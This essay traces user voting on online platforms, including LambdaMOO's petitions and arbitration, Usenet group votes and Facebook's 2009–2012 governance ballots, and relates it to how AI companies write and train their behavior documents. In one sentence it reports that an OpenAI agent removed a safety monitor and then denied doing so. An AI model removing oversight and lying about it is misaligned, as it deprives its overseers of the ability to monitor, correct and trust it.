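# Earlier platform experiments in user democracy and their lessons for AI

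## What user democracy on a platform is, and who sets AI behavior now

User democracy is any arrangement that gives the users of an online service formal power over its rules, who governs it or particular decisions. Services have tried it since the early 1990s through ballots, elections, open discussion, volunteer moderators, outside boards and tradable digital tokens. Companies that build AI models now face a similar question about who should set the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document stating how their models should act and train the models to follow it, so whoever controls the document has some control over how a model treats every user.

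### Three powers under one word

People use "democracy" for three powers that a service can hand over separately: making the rules, choosing the people who apply them, and reviewing single decisions, such as the removal of one post. Usenet, a network of discussion groups that two graduate students created in 1979, gave its users part of one of these powers and little of the other two. Any technically competent user could propose a new group. After at least three weeks of discussion came a vote, and the group passed if it won two thirds of the votes and at least 100 more yes votes than no votes, as Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023) recount in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*. Users therefore had a large say in which groups existed, but they did not choose who ran them. Moderators named their own successors, writes Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the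 University of Colorado Boulder, in *Governable Spaces* (2024), and the governing board stated in its own guidance that "Nobody" could force a moderator to obey a group's charter.

Wikipedia's contributors have more power, since they write its policies and elect its administrators. Meta's Oversight Board mainly reviews individual decisions. Users do not pick its members, though *Democracy On, Not Just Around, the Internet* (Schneider, 2024) suggests they could, by election or by lot.

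The operator of a service is whoever controls its servers, software or model and can override users in practice. By this definition, Meta is the operator of Facebook, OpenAI of ChatGPT, and Anthropic of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "operator" to mean a business that builds on Anthropic's platform.

A result is binding when the operator has promised to carry it out, and advisory when the operator has promised only to consider it. Which one applies can depend on turnout. When Facebook asked its users to vote on new terms of service in 2009, it promised to obey the result only if at least 30 percent of them took part. This kind of threshold, a minimum share of eligible voters who must take part before a result binds, is called a participation quorum. On a service with a billion users, a 30 percent quorum is 300 million people. Usenet had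 no quorum, but it required yes votes to outnumber no votes by at least 100. A vote of 150 to 40 therefore created a group however many readers the network had, while 150 to 60 fell ten votes short. Even a binding result may not be put into effect everywhere. Some Usenet administrators declined to carry groups that had won their vote.

Users who dislike a decision can also leave. The economist Albert O. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things from inside "voice". An unhappy employee, for example, can quit (exit) or complain to the boss (voice). The possibility that users will leave can restrain an operator. In the 1980s, hobbyists ran dial-up bulletin boards from home computers. Their callers often helped pay for the equipment and could move to another board in the same area code, so the hosts listened to them. Leaving is harder when a user's friends stay behind. Users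 of open-source software have a stronger form of exit called the fork, which means copying the code and continuing the project under different control.

The term "voice" is also ambiguous, and Schneider and his co-author Seth Frey distinguish two kinds. Affective voice is the chance to speak and be heard, which a feedback form offers and social media provide in abundance. Effective voice, such as a binding vote, produces "a binding effect according to transparent processes". An advisory vote falls somewhere between the two, depending on what the operator does with it.

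### Why operators start with all the power

A new service belongs to its operator, the person or company that owns or rents the machines, holds the administrator account from which every other permission derives, and writes the contract users accept when they sign up. That contract usually lets the operator change it later. Users start with only the permissions the operator grants them and the ability to leave.

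Schneider calls this default "implicit feudalism." Founders and administrators control a community and appoint their successors, and members who object can complain or leave. He traces the pattern to online bulletin boards, where the host kept the computer at home and could shut it off. Legal risk also encouraged hosts to keep control, because guides warned that they might be liable for what their users posted. In 1996, the administrators of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, still cited liability as their reason for taking back a veto over their users' decisions.

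That same year the US Congress passed Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what users post. Communities later moved onto the servers of large companies, so the founder of a group no longer owned the machine it ran on. These changes weakened both of the old reasons for giving founders absolute control, but it remained the default. Schneider's explanation is that platforms offer unpaid moderators unchecked power over their communities instead of wages.

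It is harder to say how much of this the software causes. Schneider cites a study of 683 wikis on the commercial host Wikia, most of which tended toward rule by a few. But Wikipedia runs on the same software, and its contributors built elections and written policies on top of it, which suggests that a determined community can move away from the default with a lot of work. Schneider is also open about preferring democracy on principle. He sets aside whether democratic communities work better, and he concedes that feudal arrangements may suit a community in its early days.

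Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci describe the early history more warmly than Schneider does. They see the years before the web as a time of community governance, which companies then replaced with a "customer service" model in which professionals decide and users file complaints. Growth drove the change. The internet had about 2.6 million users in 1990 and 44.4 million in 1995. Zuckerman contributed to it himself by building the moderation department of Tripod, an early host of personal web pages. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci differ from Schneider mostly in emphasis. They also report that administrators kept technical control of Usenet and LambdaMOO throughout, so users governed only as long as the administrators let them.

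### How a document becomes a model's behavior

An AI company starts from the same position as any other platform operator, but it cannot set a model's behavior the way a website sets a posting limit. To shape that behavior, it repeats a four-step process.

An AI company begins by writing a behavior document, which states how its models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which dates from 2024. The company announced the newest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's is the constitution for its Claude models, which is about 20,000 words long. Anthropic released it in January 2026, and the same text was still on the company's *Claude's Constitution* page in late November.

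Anthropic uses its constitution in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The document plays a part in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. In supervised learning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which another model can write by consulting the document. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well.

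The company then tests the model. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals use a small number of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and OpenAI also runs narrower tests for particular risks. Finally, the company releases the model in a product that adds other layers, such as monitoring, memory and usage policies. It uses problems that arise after release to revise the document.

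A model's behavior can differ from the document meant to guide it, and OpenAI lists the reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Training may lag behind a revision, since the company tries to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models. Training may also teach something nobody intended, and it never covers every situation users bring. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI issued the October revision, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may fall short of the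 document.

If users voted to amend a company's AI behavior document, the company would still have to train the amendment into a model, and users would need test results to know how well the training had worked.

### Who writes the documents, and what say users have

OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company may comment on it or propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. A group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approves the final wording. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of Anthropic's constitution. They credit three colleagues by name, many other contributors, several Claude models and external reviewers. Askell and colleagues call the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and expect to change it in important ways.

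Neither company mentions a user vote in its account of how it produced its text, but both ask people for their views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared the survey responses with the Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed some of the passages where they did not. With the October 2026 revision, it again asked the public where they disagree. Anthropic invited Claude users to describe what they want and fear from AI, and nearly 81,000 had taken part by March 2026, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. These users volunteered, so they may differ from users as a whole, and the questions concerned AI in general more than the wording of the constitution. Anthropic's researchers say they use such findings to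 change Claude's behavior. All of this input is advisory, and each company decides what to adopt.

Outside critics have asked for firmer rules about how the text changes, though not necessarily for users' benefit. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to promise that it will at least consult its employee Askell and the newest Claude Opus model about any amendment, and will say so publicly if it overrides either.

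Individual users control a good deal inside their own conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a scheme in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A user can change the model's tone, its level of detail and even the point of view it argues from, but cannot switch off rules at the highest level, which OpenAI calls "root", such as the prohibition on helping to build a bomb. These personal settings are useful, but they give users as a body no power over the boundaries or over the defaults that everyone else gets.

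### The choices a scheme has to settle

Designing or judging a scheme for an AI company involves five choices, and it helps to consider them in order because the early ones narrow the later ones.

1. Who decides? It could be every user, a random sample, elected representatives, volunteers, an appointed board or the holders of tokens.
2. On what? Users might vote on the wording of a behavior document, on its defaults, on who approves it, or on whether a particular answer broke it. Some texts suit a ballot better than others. OpenAI has aimed for rules definite enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer breaks them, while Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules. The October revision moved the Spec toward general values as well, and dropped most of its rules on style.
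3. By what procedure? This covers ballots, discussion and ratings, along with the majority and any quorum.
4. With what force, binding or advisory?
5. What stops the operator from revoking it? LambdaMOO's users had a working petition system and nothing that could prevent the administrators from reclaiming their veto. An arrangement that makes such a reversal costly or impossible is a commitment device.

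Most of the main precedents answered some of these questions and left others open. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci sketch several of these precedents in a short Nieman Lab article, *Let the community work it out* (2023).

| Precedent | Years | Power given | Status, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMOO petitions | 1993–1996 | Users could pass changes to rules and features | Administrators reclaimed a veto in 1996; the world was still online in late 2022 |
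| Facebook votes on its terms | 2009–2012 | All users could vote; binding at 30 percent turnout | Facebook ended the votes in 2012 |
| Old School RuneScape polls | 2013 onward | Players can block proposed game updates | Running in 2025 |
| EVE Online's player council | 2008 onward | Players elect representatives who advise the company | Running in 2024 |
| Community Notes on X | 2021 onward | Users write and rate notes on posts | Running in October 2023 |
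| Wikipedia | 2001 onward | Contributors write policy and elect administrators | Running in 2024 |
| Reddit's volunteer moderators | 2008 onward | Moderators set and enforce rules in one community, under site-wide rules | Running in 2024 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 2020 onward | Appointed outsiders review Meta's moderation decisions | Running in 2024 |
| DAOs, groups that run on blockchain votes | 2016 onward | Token holders vote on funds and rules | In use in 2024 |

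## Handing power from operators to users, as LambdaMOO did

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, opened the text-based world LambdaMOO for testing on October 30, 1990, and announced it officially on February 5, 1991, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. Users connected over the internet, typed commands to walk around a large house, and talked with others in the same room. In *Mudding*, Curtis called such worlds "user-extensible", meaning users could also program their own rooms and objects for others to explore.

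The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin studied LambdaMOO's politics as its users developed them. Ludlow (2001) reprinted her essay *Virtual(ly) Law* in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, with an epilogue on later events. The book also includes much of the text of the two messages in which the administrators gave up power and then took it back. Mnookin reports that by early 1996 LambdaMOO had about 6,000 registered characters, and applicants waited around eight weeks for a new one. In a survey of 583 users in December 1993, the average age was just under 24 and about three quarters said they were male.

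### The wizards withdraw

The administrators were called wizards. Curtis was the chief wizard and appointed the others. A wizard could ban or delete a character, rewrite any user's code, look up the email address behind a character, or shut down the whole world. In the early years the wizards also set the rules of conduct, settled quarrels and decided who got more "quota", the disk space a user needed to build things.

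By late 1992, more than 800 people a week were connecting from almost 30 countries, and the wizards could no longer keep order. On December 9 Curtis posted a message that users came to know as "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction". The wizards, he wrote, were "pulling out of the discipline/manners/arbitration business" and would act as systems programmers, maintaining and improving the software. He called this the last social decision they would make for the players, and said it held "whether or not you independent adults wish it". Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci point out that he gave the players no procedure for making decisions themselves.

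In March 1993, a LambdaMOO character called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a piece of code that makes other characters appear to act, to show several players' characters taking part in violent sex acts in a public room. Julian Dibbell (1993) pointed out in *A Rape in Cyberspace* that the people behind the characters were mostly university students typing at keyboards in places as far apart as New York and Sydney. The distress was still real. One victim, whose character was named legba, later told Dibbell that she had been in tears as she typed her demand for punishment.

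Legba asked the wizards to "toad" Mr. Bungle, which in LambdaMOO meant expelling him permanently. Some players answered that nobody could fairly expel him, since no rule forbade what he had done. Others wanted the wizards back in charge, and a third group thought victims should just use the command that hides another player's words. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997), an essay by a regular user who became a critic of LambdaMOO's politics, reports that after a public meeting that Mr. Bungle briefly attended, one wizard, acting on his own authority, reluctantly expelled him. The wizards had given up social decisions about three months earlier, but one of them still made a serious one because only a wizard had the technical power to carry it out.

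Curtis then set up a system of petitions and ballots, again without a vote, and a few users objected that imposing democracy by decree was undemocratic.

### How a petition became law

A petition could ask for any change that needed technical work to reach a social goal. It went through these steps:

1. A user whose character was at least 30 days old wrote the petition, and the software created a public mailing list for debating it.
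2. The author collected ten signatures. The software made every signer scroll through the full text first.
3. The author submitted the petition to the wizards for "vetting". The wizards checked that the subject suited a petition, that the wording was precise enough to carry out, that the change was technically feasible, and that it was unlikely to endanger the running of LambdaMOO or conflict with real-world law. They could not refuse because they disliked the idea. A wizard who refused explained why on the mailing list, and the author could revise the text and try again.
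4. After vetting, the author had a limited time to bring the signatures up to 5 percent of the average total vote on all ballots. Several ballots drew around 1,000 votes, counting abstentions, so this probably meant about 50 signatures.
5. The petition became a ballot, open for two weeks. Voters could change their minds until it closed, and nobody could see the running totals. It passed if yes votes outnumbered no votes by at least two to one.
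6. A wizard put the result into effect, following notes that the wizards had published before the vote.

LambdaMOO had no participation quorum like the one Facebook later used. On most ballots, only about 20 percent of the eligible users who logged on during the two-week voting period voted. Even so, voters had approved 44 ballots by February 1, 1996. Through these ballots, users gave experienced players a command to eject a misbehaving guest for an hour, let owners bar people from their rooms, changed how users obtained quota, and tried to slow population growth. Once a wizard had coded a new command, everyone had it, whereas an AI company that adopts a new rule still has to train a model to follow it.

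The proposal closest to the Bungle affair came in 1994, when a user called Nancy petitioned to make expulsion the recommended punishment for virtual rape. She had to distinguish attacks from remarks in a world of text, and she used the software's own commands to do it. Words sent with "say", "page" or "whisper" generally counted as speech, while descriptions of a character doing something, made with the "emote" command or by faking another character's actions, counted as acts. The petition would have punished sexually violent or degrading acts against a character who had not consented.

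The proposal gathered enough signatures, passed vetting and went to a ballot. Users argued over whether the line between speech and action made sense, and whether the severity of a punishment should depend on it. Stivale voted no because he thought the wording did not separate abuse from play clearly enough. The result was 541 in favor and 379 against, with 167 abstentions. Almost 59 percent of those voting yes or no were in favor, but the measure failed because it needed 758 yes votes, twice the number of no votes. An opposing proposal to ban disputes based only on the content of speech lost by 337 votes to 269.

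Voters did pass a milder measure, which added a sentence to the conduct guide saying that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment and that a single case could lead to expulsion. In one harassment case after another, users then argued over whether this sentence was law or advice, and no one had the authority to decide. A measure that created a command avoided this problem because users could see what the command did.

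### Arbitration by volunteers

The first ballot under the new system created a way to settle disputes. Any user who had suffered an actual injury could open a dispute against any other user, including a wizard. The arbitrators were volunteers who had been members for at least four months. The two sides chose one together, or were assigned one at random if they could not agree. Each dispute had a public mailing list on which anyone could comment, and many people did. The other arbitrators then reviewed the decision and overturned it if votes against it outnumbered votes for it and totaled at least five.

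An arbitrator could cut a user's quota, destroy objects, suspend the user or order an expulsion. The wizards had promised to carry out any decision that stood, so arbitration was binding in the same sense as a ballot. But an arbitrator could act only on the two parties. Decisions set no precedent, and arbitrators could not change a bad rule, even if it had caused the dispute.

Public comment sometimes softened a punishment. A player called lucifuge2 kept using commands that moved other characters to places such as "Hell" against their will. The arbitrator first proposed revealing information about where the player was connecting from. After people objected on the mailing list, the arbitrator instead put lucifuge2 in a restricted class of player for two months. The programmer who invented the class modeled it on the "time out" at their four-year-old's day care.

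In 1994 the arbitrator in a case against a player named SamIAm kept the charges and the accusers' names secret. SamIAm received a six-month suspension in his absence. One accuser had meanwhile complained to the administrator of the computer system SamIAm used at work, and SamIAm had to give up all such activity there to keep his internet access. Stivale calls this an abuse of a procedure that users had voted for in good faith. He admits that he was friendly with SamIAm, and a wizard later denied that there had been any secret proceedings. Stivale's best evidence is that he could find no statement of specific charges from the arbitrator on the dispute's mailing list.

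By the middle of the decade hardly anyone defended the arbitration system as it stood, but users could not agree on a replacement. Mnookin describes a split between "formalizers", who wanted courts and written rights, and "resisters", who thought LambdaMOO was a game and already had far too much law. One resister proposed that people settle disputes by hitting each other with virtual plastic bats. The proposal lost by only 345 votes to 376, with 268 abstentions. Several of the formalizers' proposals won simple majorities, but none reached the required two thirds. The two-thirds rule protected minorities from bad new laws, but it also kept in place an arbitration system that most politically active users disliked.

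### Where technical and social decisions ran together

Curtis's plan assumed that users could decide what should happen and that wizards could carry it out without deciding anything themselves. This was nearly true for a command that ejects a guest for an hour, because the text specified the result and left the wizard few choices.

When LambdaMOO's wizards vetted petitions, they also made social decisions. One petition proposed a game of Scrabble as an alternative way to settle disputes. The wizards refused it because two friends could invent a quarrel and agree that the winner would get extra disk quota, bypassing the proper way of distributing it. Although disk space is a technical limit, how to divide it is a social question. A proposed bill of rights waited more than a year without passing vetting because the wizards found some details of its implementation unclear. They may have been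 right, but their demand for precision kept a reform of the whole system from reaching voters.

Repairs to the software raised the same difficulty, since fixing a bug could also decide who stood trial. The arbitration code stopped arbitrators from judging anyone they had already been in a dispute with. In 1995 a character called Tchinek, apparently SamIAm returning under a new name, opened a dispute against every arbitrator and then withdrew it, which jeopardized any future case against him. According to the longer version of Stivale's essay, published by Ludlow, the wizards patched the loophole at once.

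In another case, a player wanted to own object number 93939. The software numbered objects in sequence, so he created and destroyed hundreds to reach it, using up numbers that everybody shared. A wizard named Nosredna could have stopped him directly but opened a dispute instead, and the player temporarily lost some of his programming powers. Much of the discussion was about whether this was a technical matter, which a wizard could have handled alone, or a social one, which had to go to an arbitrator.

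Enforcement also depended on the wizards because only they could look up the email address behind a character. Mr. Bungle apparently came back under another name, and the person behind lucifuge2 had already been punished as other characters. Even a purely social verdict, such as banning a person, therefore required a wizard to identify that person.

These events show that someone had to review the wizards' judgment, not that users could not have governed. In the spring of 1995, the formalizers proposed an elected court, the Judicial Review Board, to do this. It would have had the power to interpret passed ballots and hear challenges to how a wizard had vetted or implemented a petition. To bring a case, a user would have needed a direct interest in it or 15 signatures. The wizards let the proposal go to a vote even though it would have limited their power. More people voted for it than against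 it, but it did not get the two-thirds majority it needed.

### The reversal of 1996

On May 16, 1996, the wizards announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". They wrote that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one and never can be". For three and a half years they had been making social decisions, whether they meant to or not, and each time users had harassed them for breaking their promise. They were no longer willing to put up with the harassment or to justify everything they did.

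The petition system stayed, but ballots, which had been binding, were now binding only if the wizards saw no problem. When a passed ballot caused difficulties that nobody had foreseen in vetting, the wizards could reinterpret or veto any part of it. They could also refuse to vet a petition for reasons outside the five criteria, and they could veto an arbitrator's decision.

The wizards also had practical reasons. LambdaMOO ran on a single machine, and the people responsible for it could be legally liable for its use, so the wizards ruled out electing any wizard Curtis did not trust. They also said that arbitration had become too entrenched for petitions to change, a claim to which the previous year's failed ballots lent some support, and they invited users to design something better.

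Users who opposed the change could draw a different conclusion from the same record. A majority had already voted for a court to handle unclear cases, and the wizards could have voluntarily accepted something like it, but they kept those cases for themselves. One player called the day of the announcement "black Thursday". A petition asking users to consent appeared the next day, and an opponent wrote that voting on it was "similar to consenting to the sunrise every morning", since the wizards had the last word whatever the result. Another user thought the announcement had changed very little because it only ended a pretense.

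The consent ballot passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Supporters made up 74% of those who took a side, but only 46% of everyone who cast a ballot. Mnookin suggests that some voters thought opposition was pointless, others sincerely preferred rule by wizards, and many were exhausted by years of bickering, though the vote counts alone don't distinguish these motives.

The wizards also let users reject the new arrangement by voting to shut LambdaMOO down. If at least as many people voted for the shutdown as against it, the wizards would close LambdaMOO after eight weeks. Shutting it down took fewer votes than amending its rules. The vote, held in March 1997, had the largest turnout in LambdaMOO's history, with 95 in favor, 1,406 against and 68 abstaining. The result showed that users wanted LambdaMOO to continue, but not whether they wanted the wizards to have a veto, since a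 user who objected to the veto had no reason to vote for closing LambdaMOO altogether.

In the year after the reversal, users brought fewer disputes and created no major new institutions. Some noticed that the quickest way to deal with an enemy was now to persuade a friendly wizard to act. In January 1999 Tchinek accused someone of a conflict of interest, and after an angry exchange a wizard permanently expelled him without any procedure. Stivale saw this as a repeat of Mr. Bungle's removal six years earlier, except that LambdaMOO had since tried and failed to build a fair process.

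### Usenet's narrower votes

Usenet users decided a much smaller question when they voted on new discussion groups. A proposal needed the same two-thirds majority as a LambdaMOO ballot, plus the margin of 100 votes. But because it concerned a single group, whose purpose the proposer had set out in a charter, the result needed almost no interpretation.

Usenet's administrators kept control of the harder decisions. In the 1990s a law firm advertised its immigration services in 5,500 groups at once, and spam soon became a serious problem. According to Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, some administrators began blocking the worst offenders, while others objected that this violated Usenet's tradition of free speech. Users could vote on new groups, but that vote gave them no say in the dispute over blocking. The vote also required little of administrators, who could still decline to carry a group.

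## Putting rules to a vote of all users, as Facebook did

Facebook put its rules to a vote on a far larger scale than LambdaMOO, whose largest vote drew 1,569 people. Between 2009 and 2012, it held three votes open to every active user, about 200 million people at the start and more than a billion by the end. Turnout never reached half a percent. A result was binding only if 30 percent of users voted, so the company was free to ignore all three.

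### The revolt of February 2009

On February 4, 2009, Facebook changed its terms of service so that it could keep using people's content indefinitely, subject to their privacy settings. The old terms had let users remove their content at any time. A consumer blog, The Consumerist, pointed out the change, and within two days more than 100,000 users had joined protest groups on Facebook, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, replied that the company had to keep some content from departing users, such as messages they had sent to friends, as Andrews reports in *Facebook Reverses Privacy Terms Change, Goes To Users For Help*. Facebook restored the old terms after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, threatened to complain to the US Federal Trade Commission, ABC News reported in *Facebook To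 Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009).

In a press release on February 26, Facebook (2009) introduced drafts of two documents to replace the old terms. The Facebook Principles listed ten general values. The Statement of Rights and Responsibilities was the actual contract, and it ran to fewer than six pages where the old legal text had filled almost 40. Facebook also promised a procedure for changing its rules:

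1. Facebook would publish a proposed change and notify users.
2. Users would have a set period to comment. The first period lasted about 30 days and closed on March 29. Later ones could be shorter, and by 2012 the written rule was seven days.
3. If more than 7,000 users commented on a change, Facebook would put it to a vote. The two new documents would go to a vote in any case.
4. The result would be binding if more than 30 percent of active registered users voted. "Active" meant that a person had visited the site in the past 30 days.

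The company also promised a user council, which would start with the people who had written the best comments on the drafts.

Facebook gave a reason for the quorum. A spokesman told Wong (2009), in *Want to change Facebook's terms of service?*, that the company wanted a binding vote to represent a reasonable number of users and did not want a "vocal minority" to decide things. Facebook had 175 million active users that month, so Wong worked out that 52.5 million of them would have to vote. She suspected that with a bar this high the company would never have to make a change that users suggested. Anita Ramasastry, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed to a gap in the plan. Facebook had not made clear what it would do if too few people voted, Ramasastry (2009) wrote in *Is Facebook’s New “Bill of Rights” a Lasting Policy Change?*

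### What users could not vote on

Facebook kept its products out of the scheme from the beginning. It alone would decide when and how to launch a feature. These decisions had to be consistent with the Principles and the Statement, but Facebook named nobody outside the company to judge whether they were.

Five computer scientists at the University of Cambridge found many more gaps. On March 30, three weeks before the first vote, they called the plan "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They adapted the phrase from "security theatre", security engineers' term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They thought the plan made users look involved without giving them any real say.

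Their main evidence was how much Facebook still controlled. Users could vote only on changes to the Statement, not on the privacy policy and several other documents it referred to, which also bound them. Facebook could make changes for "administrative reasons", a term it had not defined, with no comment period or vote. It would write the options on each ballot and decide how long voting lasted, how prominently to advertise it and who counted as active, so it could influence both the turnout and the number of votes required. It could also propose the same change repeatedly until people tired of voting. The Cambridge group called the 30 percent threshold unjustified and probably unrealistic.

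They also criticized the comment period then under way. Facebook had spread the discussion over at least 17 boards with no way to search or sort the posts. Users had written 872 posts by March 26, 822 of them in the first three days, which is very little time to study a contract. The Statement was available in only five languages, while the site was available in 53.

The Cambridge group was right about the quorum, but some of their other fears did not come true. Facebook later added the same comment-and-vote clause to its privacy policy, which it renamed the Data Use Policy. It kept the 30-day definition of an active user, which made the quorum smaller than if it had counted everyone who had ever signed up. It also held only three votes in almost four years, too few to wear people down.

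The exclusion of products from the vote mattered more. In December 2009, eight months after the first vote, Facebook changed its website so that information users might have marked as private, such as their list of friends, became public. Users could vote on the wording of a privacy policy, but not on this change to the software. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had neither warned users nor asked for their approval.

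### Three votes

From April 20 to April 23, 2009, users voted on whether to replace the old terms with the two new documents. About 74 percent of the more than 600,000 voters chose the new documents. Ortutay (2009) noted in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* that a binding result would have needed about 60 million votes, around 100 times as many. Facebook adopted the documents anyway. Ted Ullyot, its general counsel, said the company would consider lowering the threshold for future votes.

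In June 2012 Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, opened the second vote. He wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that Facebook had not changed the process since 2009.

Facebook held the second vote because of a campaign by Max Schrems, a 24-year-old Austrian law student. Schrems had complained about the company to the data protection commissioner in Ireland, where Facebook had its European headquarters. The commissioner's office audited Facebook, which revised its Statement and its Data Use Policy partly in response. Schrems's group, Europe v. Facebook, then sought the 7,000 comments needed to force a vote. Users posted 10,500 comments in English and 30,000 in German, EPIC reported in *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012).

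The ballot offered only two options, Facebook's revised documents and the existing ones. Schrems wanted the company to collect data and show advertising only to people who had opted in, and neither option came close to that. He told The Register that users could not vote on what the 40,000 comments had asked for (*Activist claims victory in forcing Facebook vote over rule changes*, 2012). He suggested voting for the old policy, because a rejection would make Facebook try again to satisfy the Irish regulators. Of the 342,632 people who voted, 297,883 chose the old documents, according to the company statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook put the new ones into effect within hours of the vote closing. One of the changes allowed information collected by advertisers to be stored for more than 180 days, as Silicon Republic reported in *Facebook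 vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

On November 21, 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Schrage's *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* set out a plan to abolish the votes. The plan also included new filters for Facebook messages and a clause on sharing data with affiliates, the other companies in Facebook's corporate group. Users again sent in more than 7,000 comments, so Facebook had to put the changes to a vote, which ran from December 3 to December 10. Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* gave the final count as 668,872 votes, of which 589,141 were for keeping the existing documents. The other 79,731 voters supported the changes, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012).

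| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Result | Company action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New Principles and Statement, or the old terms? | More than 600,000 | About 200 million | About 0.3% | About 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Revised Statement and Data Use Policy, or the existing ones? | 342,632 | More than 900 million | About 0.04% | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |
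| December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to voting, or the existing documents? | 668,872 | About 1.06 billion | About 0.06% | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions and ended the votes |

Voters backed Facebook's proposal in 2009 and opposed its proposals in two votes in 2012. All three results were advisory, and the company went ahead with its proposal each time.

### How the quorum worked

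With 1.06 billion users, Facebook's 30 percent quorum came to 318 million people, about 475 times the number who voted in December 2012. The quorum had been 52.5 million when Facebook announced it, while the number of comments needed to force a vote stayed at 7,000. As Facebook grew, it therefore became easier for a campaign to force a vote and harder for voters to make the result binding.

A quorum of this kind also counts every abstention against the people who object, so supporters of the December proposal did best not to vote. If none of them had voted, opponents would have needed more than 318 million votes to block it. If supporters had turned out in almost equal numbers, just over 159 million votes against would have been enough, because the supporters' votes would have counted toward the quorum.

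The default outcome when a vote misses its quorum matters as much as the quorum's size, because it settles every vote if turnout is always too low. At Facebook, the company could do as it liked when too few users voted. It could instead have let a disputed change take effect only if 30 percent of users voted and most of them approved. With the same turnouts, the existing documents would have stayed in force all three times. That would have protected users in 2012, but in 2009 it would have blocked new terms that three quarters of the voters wanted.

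Under LambdaMOO's two-to-one rule, Facebook's 2009 documents would have passed and both 2012 packages would have failed. But a much larger share of users voted on LambdaMOO, while Facebook's voters were a tiny, self-selected group. Many of the June 2012 voters had probably heard about the ballot from Schrems's campaign, so the 87 percent vote against the package is weak evidence of what the other 900 million users wanted. Polling a random sample of a few thousand users would have given better evidence.

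The worry about a vocal minority was reasonable. After the first vote, Ramasastry (2009) asked in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* whether 600,000 people could legally bind everyone else to new terms, and whether users would find that democratic enough. She still wanted a lower threshold, and Facebook was content with 600,000 voters when they agreed with it. The worry is weaker when a minority can only block a change. If the June or December result had been binding, everyone would have kept the rules already in force, and the company could have returned with a better proposal. A designer could reasonably require less turnout to stop a change than to impose one.

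### Why so few people voted

Many observers blamed apathy. Jules Polonetsky, director of the Future of Privacy Forum, an industry-backed think tank, said most users "just want to poke someone and like someone and look at a picture" (Ortutay, 2012, *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*). But users had acted quickly in February 2009 when they thought Facebook was taking their photos, and voting on the documents took much more work. The old and new terms in the first vote overlapped so much that finding the differences took "an hour of eye-strain", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*. In June 2012 the new privacy policy alone was 37,000 characters long, and voters had to compare it with the old one themselves, Schaeffer (2012) complained in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute.

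Few people would do an hour's reading to cast one vote among hundreds of thousands, since a single vote almost never changes the outcome. Paul Gowder of Northwestern University points out that national elections have the same problem, with higher stakes and fewer voters. In *Platform Democracy Now!* (2023), he blames Facebook's failure partly on these ordinary weaknesses of elections, partly on bad administration and partly on a quorum so unrealistic that it was either irrational or rigged. This seems fairer than blaming apathy alone. A user who cared about privacy could still reasonably decide that voting was a waste of time, especially given the quorum.

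Critics of all three votes said Facebook had not told people about them. But a spokesman said in Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results* that in 2009 the company put messages at the top of everyone's profile in several languages, bought ads, offered virtual gifts and displayed stories about users who had voted. Julius Harper, who had co-founded one of the main protest groups, still thought it could have advertised the vote better. In June 2012 Facebook said it had shown users nearly a billion promotional messages, while Schrems said it "hid the polling center", according to Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*. Both may be right, because a billion messages to 900 million users is about one each, and a single message is easy to miss.

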